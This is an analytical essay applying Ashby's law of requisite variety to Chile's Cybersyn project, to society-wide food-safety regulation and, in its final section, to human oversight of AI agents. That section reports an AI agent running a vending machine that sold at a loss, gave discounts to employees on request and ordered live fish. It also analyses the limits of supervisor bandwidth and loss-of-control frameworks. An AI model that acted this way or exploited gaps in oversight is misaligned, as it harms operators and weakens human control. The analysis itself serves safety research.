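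Beer described the system as a tool for real-time control, but each firm could send data only once a day, and the team found it hard to get managers to do even that. Espejo recalls that data and reports arrived a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". This was still a large improvement, because the government had previously waited about six months for economic statistics. A delay of a few days may be acceptable for a slow decline in cotton stocks, but not for a strike.

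### The October strike

In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike to stop the government from creating a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. The strike threatened to halt the distribution of food and fuel and bring down the government.

Flores set up an emergency centre where officials and members of the Cybersyn team followed telex messages from the whole country to learn which roads were open and where supplies were running out, and directed trucks and fuel accordingly. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. A senior energy official at CORFO credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

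The government survived the strike, and Medina considers the network vital to its survival. The estimates of the network's effect come from people who worked on the project or for the government, and nobody can say how the strike would have ended without the network. Allende also brought three senior military officers into his cabinet to resolve the crisis.

The strike is better evidence for the value of fast communication than for Beer's model. Officials read messages and told people what to do, which they could have done without the five functions, the filter or the delayed alarms. The network did give the government more information and a quicker way to act on it, in line with Ashby's law. After the strike, CORFO used the telex data to write a daily report on production, transport and shortages for the presidential palace.

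### What the team left unfinished

Allende's own message to Congress reported that, by May 1973, 26.7% of the nationalised industries had joined the project "to some degree", and that these industries earned half of the sector's revenue. Some parts of the project were much further along than others.

| Part | Beer's intention | What the team achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | real-time information from every state enterprise | regular use, with one set of data a day from each firm |
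| Statistical filter | alarms that go first to the enterprise's manager | daily processing, with results sent straight to CORFO, according to the head of the Chilean software team |
| Economic simulator | trials of policies before their adoption | experiments only |
| Operations room | a place where managers, and later workers, could take decisions | a prototype with very limited functions |
| Same structure in plants, enterprises and sectors | five functions at every level | nothing in operation |

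The operations room became the best-known part of the project. It had seven chairs in a circle, screens on the walls, and large buttons in place of keyboards. The futures magazine Farsight notes that people changed the screens by hand, although the room looked automatic.

Beer argued that the system protected the enterprises' independence because their managers would get each alarm from the filter first and have time to respond. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, recalled that his office ran the figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying those managers. If he remembered correctly, the part of the design meant to guarantee autonomy did not operate.

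Beer's ambitions grew while the government's position weakened. He proposed meters in a sample of homes so that citizens could signal pleasure or displeasure at televised political speeches. He also wanted to extend the system from production to distribution and consumption. But Flores, who became economics minister after the strike, concluded that Cybersyn could not deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding or the threat of a coup.

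These problems were not among the disturbances the system tracked. Its indicators mainly covered the flow of materials and products through factories, while much of the damage to the economy came from elsewhere. Beer later conceded that the team's model "could not adequately represent changes" that had taken place under Allende.

On 8 September 1973, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. Officers tried and failed to understand Cybersyn, then dismantled the room. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) tells the project's full history. The coup ended the trial before the team had completed the system, so nobody can know whether a finished system would have improved the economy.

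### Freedom and central control

While Cybersyn was being built, a Chilean news magazine compared it to Big Brother, and the British magazine *New Scientist* printed criticism of its centralised design. *Is the Viable System Model of Organization Inimical to the Concept of Human Freedom?* notes that many critics have thought the model hostile to freedom, often because of its use in Chile. The military government of Brazil and the apartheid government of South Africa evidently thought a system like Cybersyn would suit their purposes, since both asked Beer to build them one.

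Beer answered that he had designed the system to give power away. Enterprises would keep almost complete control of their operations, and workers would help to design the models of their own factories. *The Science of the Unknowable*, a history of his work, supports this account. It interprets all his projects as starting from the view that the world can always surprise us and that nobody can dominate it through knowledge. That view is a reason to leave decisions to people close to the problem.

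Other people could use the same tools against these aims. If a ministry cut every recovery period to zero, the network and the filter would stay the same, but the enterprises would lose their independence. Beer warned in April 1973 that the tools "could become instruments of oppression" if people used them separately from the rest of the design. By then the telex network was the only part in regular use.

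The engineers were also instructed to work with committees of workers, but they often talked down to workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. An engineer who modelled the textile industry wrote to Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that managers accepted the work as a way to make traditional management more effective. Employees at one electrical appliance maker did use the indicators to calculate bonuses, but the firm dropped Cybersyn after the interventor who supported it left.

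Beer had another reply to critics who object that people have free will. He wrote that people accept limits when they take on a role, and that those who find a system oppressive can leave it. This is a poor answer for the citizens of a country, to which Beer also applied the model, though it may be true of an employee with other offers.

### Purpose and power

The Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich published a critique of the Chilean project in 1981, and Beer replied in print two years later. Ulrich objected that a method for designing effective systems cannot establish whether their purposes are justified, or give the people affected a say in those purposes. Michael Jackson, a British management scholar, has similarly argued that the model offers little help with politics and culture inside organisations.

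Beer accepted part of this. He considered cybernetics neutral and thought it should serve an ideology but not supply one. He also described the purpose of a health system as the most confusing question of his career, because it had as many answers as there were interests involved. In his view the model reveals such disputes rather than creating them, since anyone who applies it has to say who belongs in System 5.

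Making a dispute visible does not settle it. Beer held that only the top of an organisation can resolve a conflict between the needs of its parts. This helps little when people disagree about who should be at the top. In the October strike, the government treated the truck owners as a disturbance. The truck owners could just as well have treated the government's plan for a state trucking company as a disturbance to their livelihoods. The law of requisite variety applies equally to both sides.

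Espejo replies that variety helps to explain power. He argues that once people agree on a purpose, those who can distinguish more situations and have more options will have more influence. He also criticises hierarchies, both Soviet and capitalist, for balancing varieties by coercion. His account is useful for describing unequal influence, such as the advantage a head office with figures from every mill has in an argument about closures with mills that see only their own. But Espejo's argument depends on agreement about the purpose, which Ulrich and Jackson say the model cannot provide.

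### The evidence for the model

Some commentators have called Cybersyn science fiction. Espejo concedes that criticisms of how the team carried out the project may be fair, but says its great contribution was the viable system model, not the technology. However, Chile tested the technology more than the model. The telex network worked, but the model's five-part structure was never put into practice.

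Later projects separated the software from the viable system model again. In Uruguay, a team adapted the forecasting software for the president's office in the 1980s, and Espejo found no results there that concerned the model. In Europe, his own company began by installing the software, but its clients were more interested in help with understanding their organisational structures. This indicates that managers found the model useful for thinking about their organisations, though their willingness to pay for advice is weak evidence that it improved results.

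Beer lists applications of the model in bakeries, steelworks, banks, railways, hospitals and governments, and cites a biologist who found the same structure in cells and honeybee colonies. He does not claim "success" for massive change, and he says nobody had kept a systematic archive. *Graham Berrisford on Beer and Ashby* (2019) attributes the model's apparent usefulness to the experience of Beer and the consultants who use it. A skilled consultant might have found the same faults with another checklist, and case studies that consultants write about their own clients cannot rule that out.

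Beer said that nobody can prove a model and that the right test is whether it could turn out to be false. It is hard to see what evidence would count against the viable system model. If an organisation lacks one of the five functions and still survives, Beer can reply that it survives badly, as he did about universities and hospitals. If an analyst can't find System 4 in the head office, they may find it in the habits of a sales team. Espejo remembers that the Chilean team could not tell from Beer's book whether a factory's quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4.

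In a fairer test, assessors would rate many similar companies on the five functions without knowing how well each company was doing. Their ratings would have to agree with one another. Researchers could then follow the companies for ten years to see whether those missing a function failed more often.

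## Whether a society has a regulator whose variety can be counted

A company's head office can list its own powers, but nobody could list the powers that regulate most of the outcomes people in a country care about. Anyone who applies Ashby's law to a society has to say what the regulator is, which variables it should keep within limits, and how to count its responses and the disturbances it meets. Food safety is a fairly easy test case because nearly everybody agrees that food should not make people ill, and many kinds of organisation help to prevent such illness.

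### Who regulates the food

By Ashby's definition, everyone who selects responses to disturbances belongs to the regulator, so the regulator of food safety includes many people outside the food inspectorate. An inspector may visit a restaurant once a year, but the restaurant cooks every day. Between visits, a cook throws away chicken that smells wrong, a supermarket audits its suppliers, an insurer charges more to a firm with a record of claims, and a doctor reports that four patients ate at the same wedding. A court may award damages to a customer who fell ill, and the neighbours may stop eating at the restaurant.

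The law still holds if the regulator, R, is the combination of everybody's responses. The proof doesn't require the parts of R to share a purpose or know about each other. An analyst who counts only the inspectorate's powers may therefore underestimate the variety of R and predict epidemics that don't happen. Adding up everyone's separate variety would overestimate it, because a cook and an inspector who would throw away the same chicken provide only one response.

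The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for expecting regulation to be dispersed in this way. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, and that no planner could gather it. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why. In *Complexity Rising* (2002), Bar-Yam makes a similar point about large cities, where food is available every day even though nobody plans the whole supply for the thousands of shops and restaurants, which all have different needs.

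Prices work less well for safety than for supply. Bar-Yam notes that a market sums up everything about a resource in one variable, its value. A shopper notices an empty shelf at once, but a diner can't see bacteria, may fall ill two days later, and may never learn which meal was responsible. The price of a meal can reflect its safety only after someone else, such as a laboratory or a court, links the illness to the seller.

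The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements that were neither markets nor central government. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers and fishers who made their own rules for pastures, irrigation canals and fishing grounds and checked on one another, in some places for centuries. It also describes groups that failed. Governance is polycentric when it has many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take each other into account. In food safety, these centres would include town inspectorates, trade associations and large buyers.

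*Polycentric Control and Requisite Variety* (2023) connects this idea with Ashby's law through speed. It assumes that a complex problem produces signals at many frequencies, and that each layer of control misses some because its feedback takes a certain time. A cook can react to a fridge that fails this afternoon, an inspectorate to a kitchen that gets dirtier over a year, and a court to a bad practice that has lasted ten years. The account is plausible, but someone would have to check whether food safety problems do produce signals at many frequencies.

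### Who chose the variables

Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, stresses that the law covers only the variables a controller has chosen to control. An inspectorate may judge itself by recorded cases of food poisoning, while a restaurant owner cares about staying in business, a cheesemaker about permission to use unpasteurised milk, and a poor family about the price of meat. Berrisford also cites Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, for the warning that economists mistake the variables they can measure for the ones that matter most. Cybersyn's indicators had this weakness, and so do recorded cases of food poisoning, which leave out everybody who was ill at home and never saw a doctor. A ministry could also lower the recorded number without preventing any illness, by making the forms so long that doctors report fewer cases.

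In a dispersed system, no one has to have chosen the essential variable. Illness may stay low because restaurant owners fear for their profits and cooks take pride in their work. An observer who picks illness as the variable will conclude that the system regulates well, while one who picks the number of local cheeses on sale may conclude that it regulates badly. Observers have to choose the variable before they see the data, because otherwise any system will look like a good regulator of whatever happened to stay constant.

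### How to count

Berrisford counts four possible states for a citizen who is either rich or poor and either communist or capitalist, then asks how many states a nation of a million such citizens would have. He adds that a large business may maintain thousands of variables, which makes its variety "incalculable, and well-nigh infinite".

The difficulty shrinks once somebody has said what the responses are. For a city with 1,000 restaurants, each of them clean or dirty, the count could be any of these:

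| What the regulator must distinguish | Number of states | Variety (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| which restaurants are dirty | 2^1000 | 1,000 |
| how many are dirty | 1,001 | 10 |
| whether more than 50 are dirty | 2 | 1 |

An inspectorate that must send someone to every dirty kitchen needs the first count, while a finance ministry that decides once a year whether to pay for extra inspectors needs only the last.

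A society's regulatory variety is finite, but counting it requires a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes that nobody has written. An engineer can fill in such a table by trying each response against each disturbance. Researchers can't rerun a disease outbreak with a different response, but they can compare similar towns that responded differently. Many responses are habits, threats and reputations that appear in no records, so to count effective variety, researchers would have to watch what people do when something goes wrong.

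### Steady outcomes with nobody in control

Empowerment requires an agent that can act, and Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also requires goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Groups can have control in this sense, but only if they can set goals. Ashby's law requires only responses that depend on disturbances, so a society that cannot set goals may still have a regulator in Ashby's sense.

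For example, suppose a dairy, a shop and a café each test every batch of milk and throw away the bad ones. If the tests are perfect, no customer falls ill, and no firm can change that by starting or stopping its own tests. With illness as the observed state, each firm has zero empowerment as long as the other two keep testing. If all three stopped, customers could fall ill, so the group has an influence that no member has. But the firms may never have met, and it would be odd to say that they had set a goal.

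Real tests miss some bad batches. If each test misses one in ten, and the misses are independent, one bad batch in a thousand reaches customers. If the café stops testing, one in a hundred does. Each firm now has a little influence, and the system works well because the firms make different mistakes. If they all bought test kits that missed the same batches, one bad batch in ten would get through.

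The opposite case is a minister who can ban any food in the country by signing an order, and so has great influence over illness. Most outbreaks start in a single kitchen, and they are over by the time reports reach the ministry six weeks later. Illness could therefore stay far above the limit for years, even though the minister has more power over food than anyone else. If the minister then abolished the town inspectorates to act more freely, food would become less safe even as the ministry gained power.

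Some cyberneticians treat society itself as the agent. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, describes global society as a living system with a metabolism and a nervous system. The comparison doesn't specify society's goals or actions, and nobody can calculate society's empowerment without a list of its actions. We can still count variety by Ashby's method, whether or not society is an agent.

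### Variety at every scale

A dispersed regulator can have plenty of variety in total and still fail because its parts do not act together. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) defines the scale of a behaviour as the number of coordinated parts it involves. Under its multiscale law of requisite variety, a system must have at least as much variety at each scale as the events at that scale that need different responses.

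Imagine eight towns, each with its own food office. Each office can close a dirty kitchen or leave it open, and can clear a suspect product from the shops or leave it there. This gives an office four possible actions, or 2 bits if they are equally likely. The offices' variety at each scale depends on how they coordinate:

| How the offices act | Scale 1 (bits) | Scale 2 (bits) | Scales 3 and 4 (bits at each) | Scales 5 to 8 (bits at each) | Sum over all eight scales |
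|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all independently | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| in four pairs | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| in two teams of four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| all identically | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| identically on products, independently on kitchens | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The sum is the same in every row. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, prove that it always equals the total of the parts' individual varieties, and call this the sum rule. Coordination shifts variety from small scales to large ones. Compared with fully independent offices, those in the last row have 7 fewer bits at scale 1 and 1 more bit at each of the seven larger scales.

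Suppose a national brand of sausage is either contaminated in all eight towns or safe in all of them, and each town may separately have a dirty kitchen. If every possibility is equally likely, the offices need 9 bits at scale 1 and 1 bit at each larger scale. Only the offices in the last row have enough at every scale. Independent offices have 16 bits at scale 1, but some will remove the sausages from shops while others leave them there. Offices that always act identically will remove the sausages everywhere, but to close a dirty kitchen in one town they must close kitchens in all eight.

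To calculate the variety at each scale, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam start with all the parts in one group. The variety at scale 1 is the entropy of that group. They then split one group in two, and repeat this until every part is alone. When a split brings the number of groups to n, the variety at scale n is

C(n) = I(A;B)

where A and B are the two new groups. They split the environment in the same way. If every office responds correctly, its action reveals what its town needed. Any information that two groups of towns have in common must therefore also appear in the actions of the matching groups of offices, so C(n) for the offices can't be smaller than C(n) for the towns.

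The figures can depend on the order of the splits. For the two teams of four, the table assumes that the first three splits each cut through both teams. If an analyst separates the teams first, they have 4 bits at scale 1, none at scale 2, and 2 bits at each of the other six scales. The sum is still 16, but 2 bits appear at scale 8 even though no more than four offices ever act together. The law holds for every order, provided the analyst uses the same order for the offices and the towns. A shortfall under any order therefore proves that the offices cannot meet the towns' needs. Offices with enough variety under every order may still respond incorrectly.

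The trade-off also assumes a fixed set of parts with a fixed set of actions. An office that hires staff or gains a new legal power can increase its variety at one scale without losing any at another.

Coordination can also link the wrong people for a task. In an example from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's introduction, two pairs of friends have to move two 200-pound couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds and can coordinate only with their own friend. If one member of each pair goes to each couch, neither couch moves. A farm inspectorate and a restaurant inspectorate, each well coordinated internally, could fail in the same way to stop a germ that travels from a farm to a restaurant.

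Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that their formalism does not deal with causes. The eight offices might clear the sausages at the same time because a ministry ordered it, or because each read the same laboratory notice. The law requires coordinated action but doesn't specify how it comes about, so it can't by itself show that a society needs central control or should avoid it. Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, nevertheless concludes from the law that central planning is inadequate for many social problems. That conclusion needs another premise about how much the people at the centre can handle.

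### Two laws about hierarchy

*Complexity Rising* describes an ideal hierarchy, in which two people who want to work together have to ask the boss they share. Everything that one part of the organisation does to another must therefore pass through a manager. Bar-Yam concludes that the hierarchy amplifies the scale of the top person's behaviour, but the collective behaviour can't be more complex than that person.

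Twenty regional food offices form 190 pairs. If each pair needs to cooperate once every ten days and must go through the director, the director receives 19 requests a day. A director who can handle only ten falls further behind every day, while offices that call each other directly have no queue.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam add that choosing the right responses can be much harder than having them. Ten responses can be matched to ten conditions in 3,628,800 ways. Identifying the correct full set of matches takes about 22 bits, compared with 3.3 bits to identify a condition. The 22-bit figure makes the task look harder than it is if the people at the top can learn one match at a time. If each trial shows whether a response works for one condition, they need at most 45 trials to learn them all.

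A director can also avoid Bar-Yam's limit fairly easily, by ordering all the offices once to share samples whenever they find the same germ. That single order covers all 190 pairs of offices. Bar-Yam would call the resulting contacts between offices "lateral influence", and he accepts that real organisations have it. His limit therefore applies strictly only to an ideal hierarchy. To apply it to a real one, somebody would have to measure how much of the coordination passes through the top.

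As evidence, Bar-Yam cites the collapse of the Soviet bloc's planned economies, the end of dictatorships in Central and South America, and companies that removed layers of middle management. These cases fit his account, but they have other possible explanations. A Soviet shop manager, for instance, had little to gain from stocking what customers wanted. Bar-Yam also does not systematically compare these cases with hierarchies that survived, such as the supermarket chains that he notes coordinate large supply systems.

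The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979), which extended Ashby's theory to social hierarchies. According to the law, a society needs more hierarchy to get the same result when its regulators are less able and less certain what to do. Joslyn (1993) quotes the law in full in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*.

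Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* explains that one control loop removes some of the variety in the disturbances and a second loop above it may remove what is left, so weaker loops require more levels. If food can become contaminated in 64 equally likely ways that all need different responses, the inspectors face 6 bits of variety. Three levels that each remove 2 bits are enough. If training raises that to 3 bits per level, two levels are enough. But every level adds noise and delay. If each level garbles one report in ten, 73% of reports get through three levels intact, compared with 81% through two.

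The arithmetic supports more regulation, but not necessarily more levels. Three inspectors working on separate parts of the problem can also remove 2 bits each, without any of them commanding the others. Berrisford gives the example of the kidneys and the liver, which regulate different properties of the blood without sharing information. Levels become useful when the inspectors' tasks interfere with each other, but Aulin's law does not measure this interference.

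Aulin also drew a political conclusion, which van der Zouwen (1983), in *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; The Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, summarises as "democracy flourishes as the economy grows". Aulin's reasoning is that a society needs less hierarchy when it produces more per head. Obvious exceptions include India, which became a democracy while it was poor, and the rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf. A defender of the law can reply that those monarchies have more hierarchy than they need. Testing that reply would require measuring how much hierarchy a country needs without looking at how much it has.

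If a town's inspectors cannot cope, Aulin's law suggests adding another level of management, and Bar-Yam's argument suggests letting the inspectors talk to each other. *Transitions in the Organization of Human Societies* describes another outcome in small societies where everybody communicates with everybody. A group that becomes too diverse splits until its parts are small enough to manage, and the anthropologist Gregory Johnson collected many such cases in 1982. The growth in the number of pairs helps to explain why, since ten people form 45 pairs and forty people form 780. An analyst who knows only that a group lacks variety therefore can't predict whether it will add managers, build networks or split.

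### Contested goals and moving targets

A critic could object that a society has no agreed set of acceptable outcomes. A health ministry may want no illness from cheese, while cheesemakers want unpasteurised cheese to stay on sale. One reply is to check whether the ministry has a response that meets each goal separately, and then whether it has one that meets both. If it can meet its own goal but not both, it has enough variety to prevent illness. The two sides disagree about what to give up, and only a new response, such as a better test for the cheese, would remove the conflict. Anyone who blames a failure on low variety must first show that some response could have satisfied everyone whose goals they count.

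*Elements of a cybernetic epistemology* uses Ashby's law to work out what happens when several systems pursue their own goals. It finds that they can conflict, cooperate or form a hierarchy, and that a hierarchy can then grow, become suppressive or perish. This useful list of possibilities covers almost everything that could happen between a ministry and the cheesemakers it regulates, but it gives no basis for predicting which will happen.

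Unlike frost or wind, the people under regulation respond to the rules. In 2008, milk suppliers in China added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk because the standard test for protein measured nitrogen. A count of disturbances from earlier years would not have included this trick. Ashby's game can represent such a cheat as a player D who studies R's rule before moving. The counting version of the law still applies, but the list of D's moves must then include tricks that nobody has invented yet.

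In Ashby's formula, uncertainty about how a regulator will respond to a known disturbance, H(R|D), makes regulation worse. This effect can reverse when the people being regulated adapt to the regulator. Suppose an inspector visits one of ten restaurants each day. If the inspector follows a fixed timetable, nine owners know each morning that they won't be inspected. If the inspector chooses at random, all ten face a one-in-ten chance of a visit, and more of them keep their kitchens clean. The randomness helps because it changes how often disturbances occur, which Ashby's formula treats as fixed.

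The most damaging objection is that unmeasured variety can explain any failure after the fact. Feaver and Sheehy, in *Designing Effective Regulation*, report that more flexible methods have superseded rigid command-and-control rules, and that many people blame the newer approaches to bank regulation for contributing to the global financial crisis. A believer in the law can explain a rigid regulator's failure by saying that it had too few responses, and a flexible regulator's failure by saying that its effective variety was low or that the banks' variety was higher still. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam concede that nobody has precisely calculated the profiles in their social examples, which include healthcare and the eurozone, but they reply that a rough comparison is enough when the mismatch is large. That is reasonable if somebody makes the comparison before the failure. But they also write that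 "problems of one form or another will be inevitable" while a mismatch lasts, and since every institution has such problems, this prediction would hold whether or not there was a mismatch.

### What a testable claim would have to specify

To make a claim about a society's variety testable, its author would have to put the following in writing before looking at the results:

- the essential variable, its limits, and who chose them
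- the people and organisations that count as the regulator
- the disturbances over a stated period, grouped by whether they need different responses
- the responses that those people use in practice, and whether they can complete them in time
- the scale at which each response has to work
- the result that would count against the claim

For example, suppose a region's records contain 40 kinds of food-poisoning incident, and the limit is 20 cases per incident. Researchers find that for 30 kinds, somebody in the region regularly uses a response that works within a week. For the other ten, an effective response exists abroad but nobody in the region uses it. The researchers predict that incidents of those ten kinds will exceed 20 cases more often than the rest over the next five years. They also choose half of the region's towns at random to receive the ten missing responses, and predict that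 the gap will close in those towns and remain in the others.

If the new responses make no difference, lack of variety was not the main problem, and slow reports or weak incentives become more likely explanations. If the 30 covered kinds exceed the limit as often as the other ten, a working response is evidently not enough, and the researchers would need to find out who failed to use it.

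## Whether automated systems outrun human institutions

Food inspectors and cooks work at roughly the same speed. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using software tools, can work all night, and its owner can run a thousand copies at once. Several writers have used Ashby's law to argue that human institutions cannot keep up with such systems. Their argument has three premises:

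1. Automated systems increase the variety of relevant disturbances and the rate at which they arrive.
2. The capacity of institutions to sense, decide and act grows more slowly.
3. Institutions cannot make up the difference by other means.

If all three are true, some essential variable will eventually leave its limits. The word "relevant" matters because an agent can phrase the same email in a million ways without threatening any essential variable.

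The second premise compares growth rates, but predicting when an institution will fall behind also requires knowing how much capacity it has at the start relative to what it needs. Suppose relevant disturbances double every year while an institution's capacity grows by half. An institution that starts with exactly enough capacity falls behind at once. One that starts with twice what it needs keeps up for about 2.4 years, and one that starts with four times what it needs keeps up for about 4.8 years. The third premise concerns remedies, such as automatic filters, and one can test the first two without it.

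### New behaviour and new disturbances

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, recount that Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

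Few shopkeepers would have listed these events as risks, which supports the first premise. But an owner who only wants to limit losses can respond to all of them by switching the machine off, so the requisite variety for that goal is small even though the agent's behaviour varies greatly. An owner who also wants to make a profit has a harder task, because switching the machine off also stops sales.

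Speed needs the same care. By the data-rate theorem, a faster process requires faster feedback only if its errors grow when nobody corrects them.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell define control by the goals that people can set and achieve, so people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. For example, a country whose food supply fails because of a software fault has lost control of something it cares about, even if the software has no goals.

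Chin and his co-authors say that anyone in control needs four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention; requisite variety; and an organisation whose parts do not work against one another.

A shortage of variety can take several forms in this account. A heating system may lack the power for a blizzard, a firefighter's hose may not reach the building, and a security guard who passes a door every three minutes leaves it unwatched in between. An organisation with a good response to each disturbance can still fail when too many arrive together. A company that can easily answer one request for information may miss the legal deadline if a thousand people ask at once.

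AI can increase an institution's variety. For example, it lets people who cannot program write simple software, and its predictions of protein structures let medical researchers run analyses they could not do before. AI can also reduce that variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an experiment in which people worked on fractions with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

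The payments company Klarna experienced both effects. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes for human staff. Klarna cut back its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and promised to rehire. The company could answer more queries an hour but had lost responses to some kinds of query, and a single figure for its "variety" would not show these two changes separately.

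AI also adds to what institutions must handle. Courts face fake evidence that is easy to make and hard to check. Chin and colleagues connect this with Brandolini's law, the maxim that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much effort as producing it. If a false claim takes one minute to write and ten to refute, and AI cuts the writing time to six seconds, the ratio rises from 10 to 100. It rises less if AI also speeds up checking. The maxim is a rule of thumb, so an analyst would have to time both tasks in a real court to find the actual ratio.

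Their example from science is arXiv, an open-access archive where researchers post papers. AI made it easy to mass-produce surveys of existing research, and the volume overwhelmed the archive's moderators. In 2025 arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it would consider them.

This case supports the first premise, because somebody has to decide about every submission, but it only partly supports the second. The moderators could not continue in the old way, but the archive was able to respond with one new rule. That rule moved the work to peer reviewers, who also face large numbers of AI-written papers, and it took a quick route to publication away from honest survey authors. Without figures for submissions and moderators, nobody can say how large the shortfall was.

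### An inequality that no supervisor can fail

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) make the much stronger claim that unaided human oversight of AI agents in companies "fails mathematically, not managerially". They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed. The claim concerns human supervision, the third of the framework's four layers of governance. The others are the individual agent, groups of interacting agents, and the operation of the whole fleet.

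They state the condition for adequate oversight as

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. But the right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents' behaviour and the overseer's responses, and mutual information can never be larger than H(O). The inequality therefore holds for every possible overseer.

Suppose the agents choose among 1,024 equally likely actions, so the entropy of their actions, H(A), is 10 bits. If a supervisor approves everything, the entropy of the supervisor's decisions, H(O), is zero. Knowing those decisions doesn't reduce uncertainty about the actions, so H(A|O) is still 10 bits, and the condition H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O) becomes 0 ≥ 0. If a supervisor instead rejects half of the actions by a fixed rule, both sides equal one bit. The inequality cannot show that human oversight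 fails, because even a supervisor who approves everything without looking satisfies it.

Ashby's law gives a condition that a supervisor can fail. If the supervisor follows a fixed rule and the outcome may have at most h bits of uncertainty, the law requires

H(O) ≥ H(A) − K − h

If K and h are both zero, a supervisor of these agents needs 10 bits, and one who can only approve or reject has at most one bit. But K is zero only if, for a fixed response, each of the 1,024 actions leads to a different outcome. Suppose 1,000 of the actions are harmless, 24 would cause damage, and rejecting an action always prevents the damage. The supervisor could then keep the company safe by rejecting everything, which requires no variety, and would need only two responses to also get the useful work done. The variety a supervisor needs therefore depends on K, which Telukunta and colleagues leave out.

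Their second inequality allows for tools that help supervisors, such as automatic summaries and alerts:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

Here G is the gain from the tools. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to block any deployment that would fail this condition at its busiest moment. Unlike the first inequality, this one can fail, but the required gain depends on the unit a company chooses for measuring variety. If supervisors can distinguish 100 situations and agents can produce 10,000, the required gain is 100 when the company counts situations. If the company measures variety in bits, the figures are about 6.6 and 13.3, and the required gain is 2.

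Telukunta and colleagues measure neither inequality. They acknowledge that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in production, and none of their three empirical studies estimates it. The studies classify 62 documented failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments by layer. AI models did much of the classification of the failures, and the first author settled disagreements.

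The results give mixed support to the claim about oversight. Weak supervision contributed to 69% of the 62 failures but was the primary cause of only two. The coding rule partly explains the low figure, since it assigned each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it, usually the individual agent. Telukunta and colleagues had also predicted that supervision would most often be the weakest layer in the 35 deployments, but the weakest was the control of interactions between agents, which scored zero in every deployment. On a scale from 0 to 1, supervision averaged 0.23, close to control of individual agents (0.25) and fleet operations (0.24). The scores reflect the controls that companies describe in public, so they don't measure how well supervisors cope.

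The paper is more useful on growth. When a company automates the release of new agents, it can add them faster than it can add supervision. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Only pairs that share memory, tools or messages can interfere, so these counts are upper limits on how many pairs can interfere. Telukunta and colleagues add that on platforms they have run, supervision became the bottleneck once releases were automatic. This directly supports the second premise, though it rests on their own experience and they give no figures.

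### Ten bits a second

The idea that human variety is fixed has some basis in psychology. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises a survey by Zheng and Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which compared information rates across activities such as typing, movement, perception and memory. The rates were typically around 10 bits a second, even though the activities use very different senses and muscles.

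The figure counts only information that changes the result of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke does not. If a fast typist enters ten characters a second, and the text is predictable enough that each character carries about one bit, the rate is about 10 bits a second.

At that rate, a supervisor can make at most 288,000 bits' worth of choices in an eight-hour day. The comparable figure for an agent includes only the differences in its behaviour that call for a different response, not everything it writes.

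Suppose a fleet of agents takes a million actions a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and a supervisor has to stop exactly those. The correct decisions carry about 0.0114 bits per action, or 11,400 bits a day, which a person could communicate in 19 minutes, given efficient coding. Finding the thousand harmful actions is harder. If a person needs ten seconds to examine each action, checking them all takes ten million seconds, a full day's work for about 350 people. The actual review time has to be measured by timing reviewers, because it can't be derived from Ashby's law or the psychology of typing.

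The limit of ten bits a second is also an estimate for one person doing one task. An institution's capacity depends at least as much on how it divides the work. A thousand inspectors working on separate cases can together make choices a thousand times as fast as one, while a committee that must agree on one answer may be slower than any of its members. Some decisions also cover far more cases than others. A legislator votes once on a rule that then governs millions of cases.

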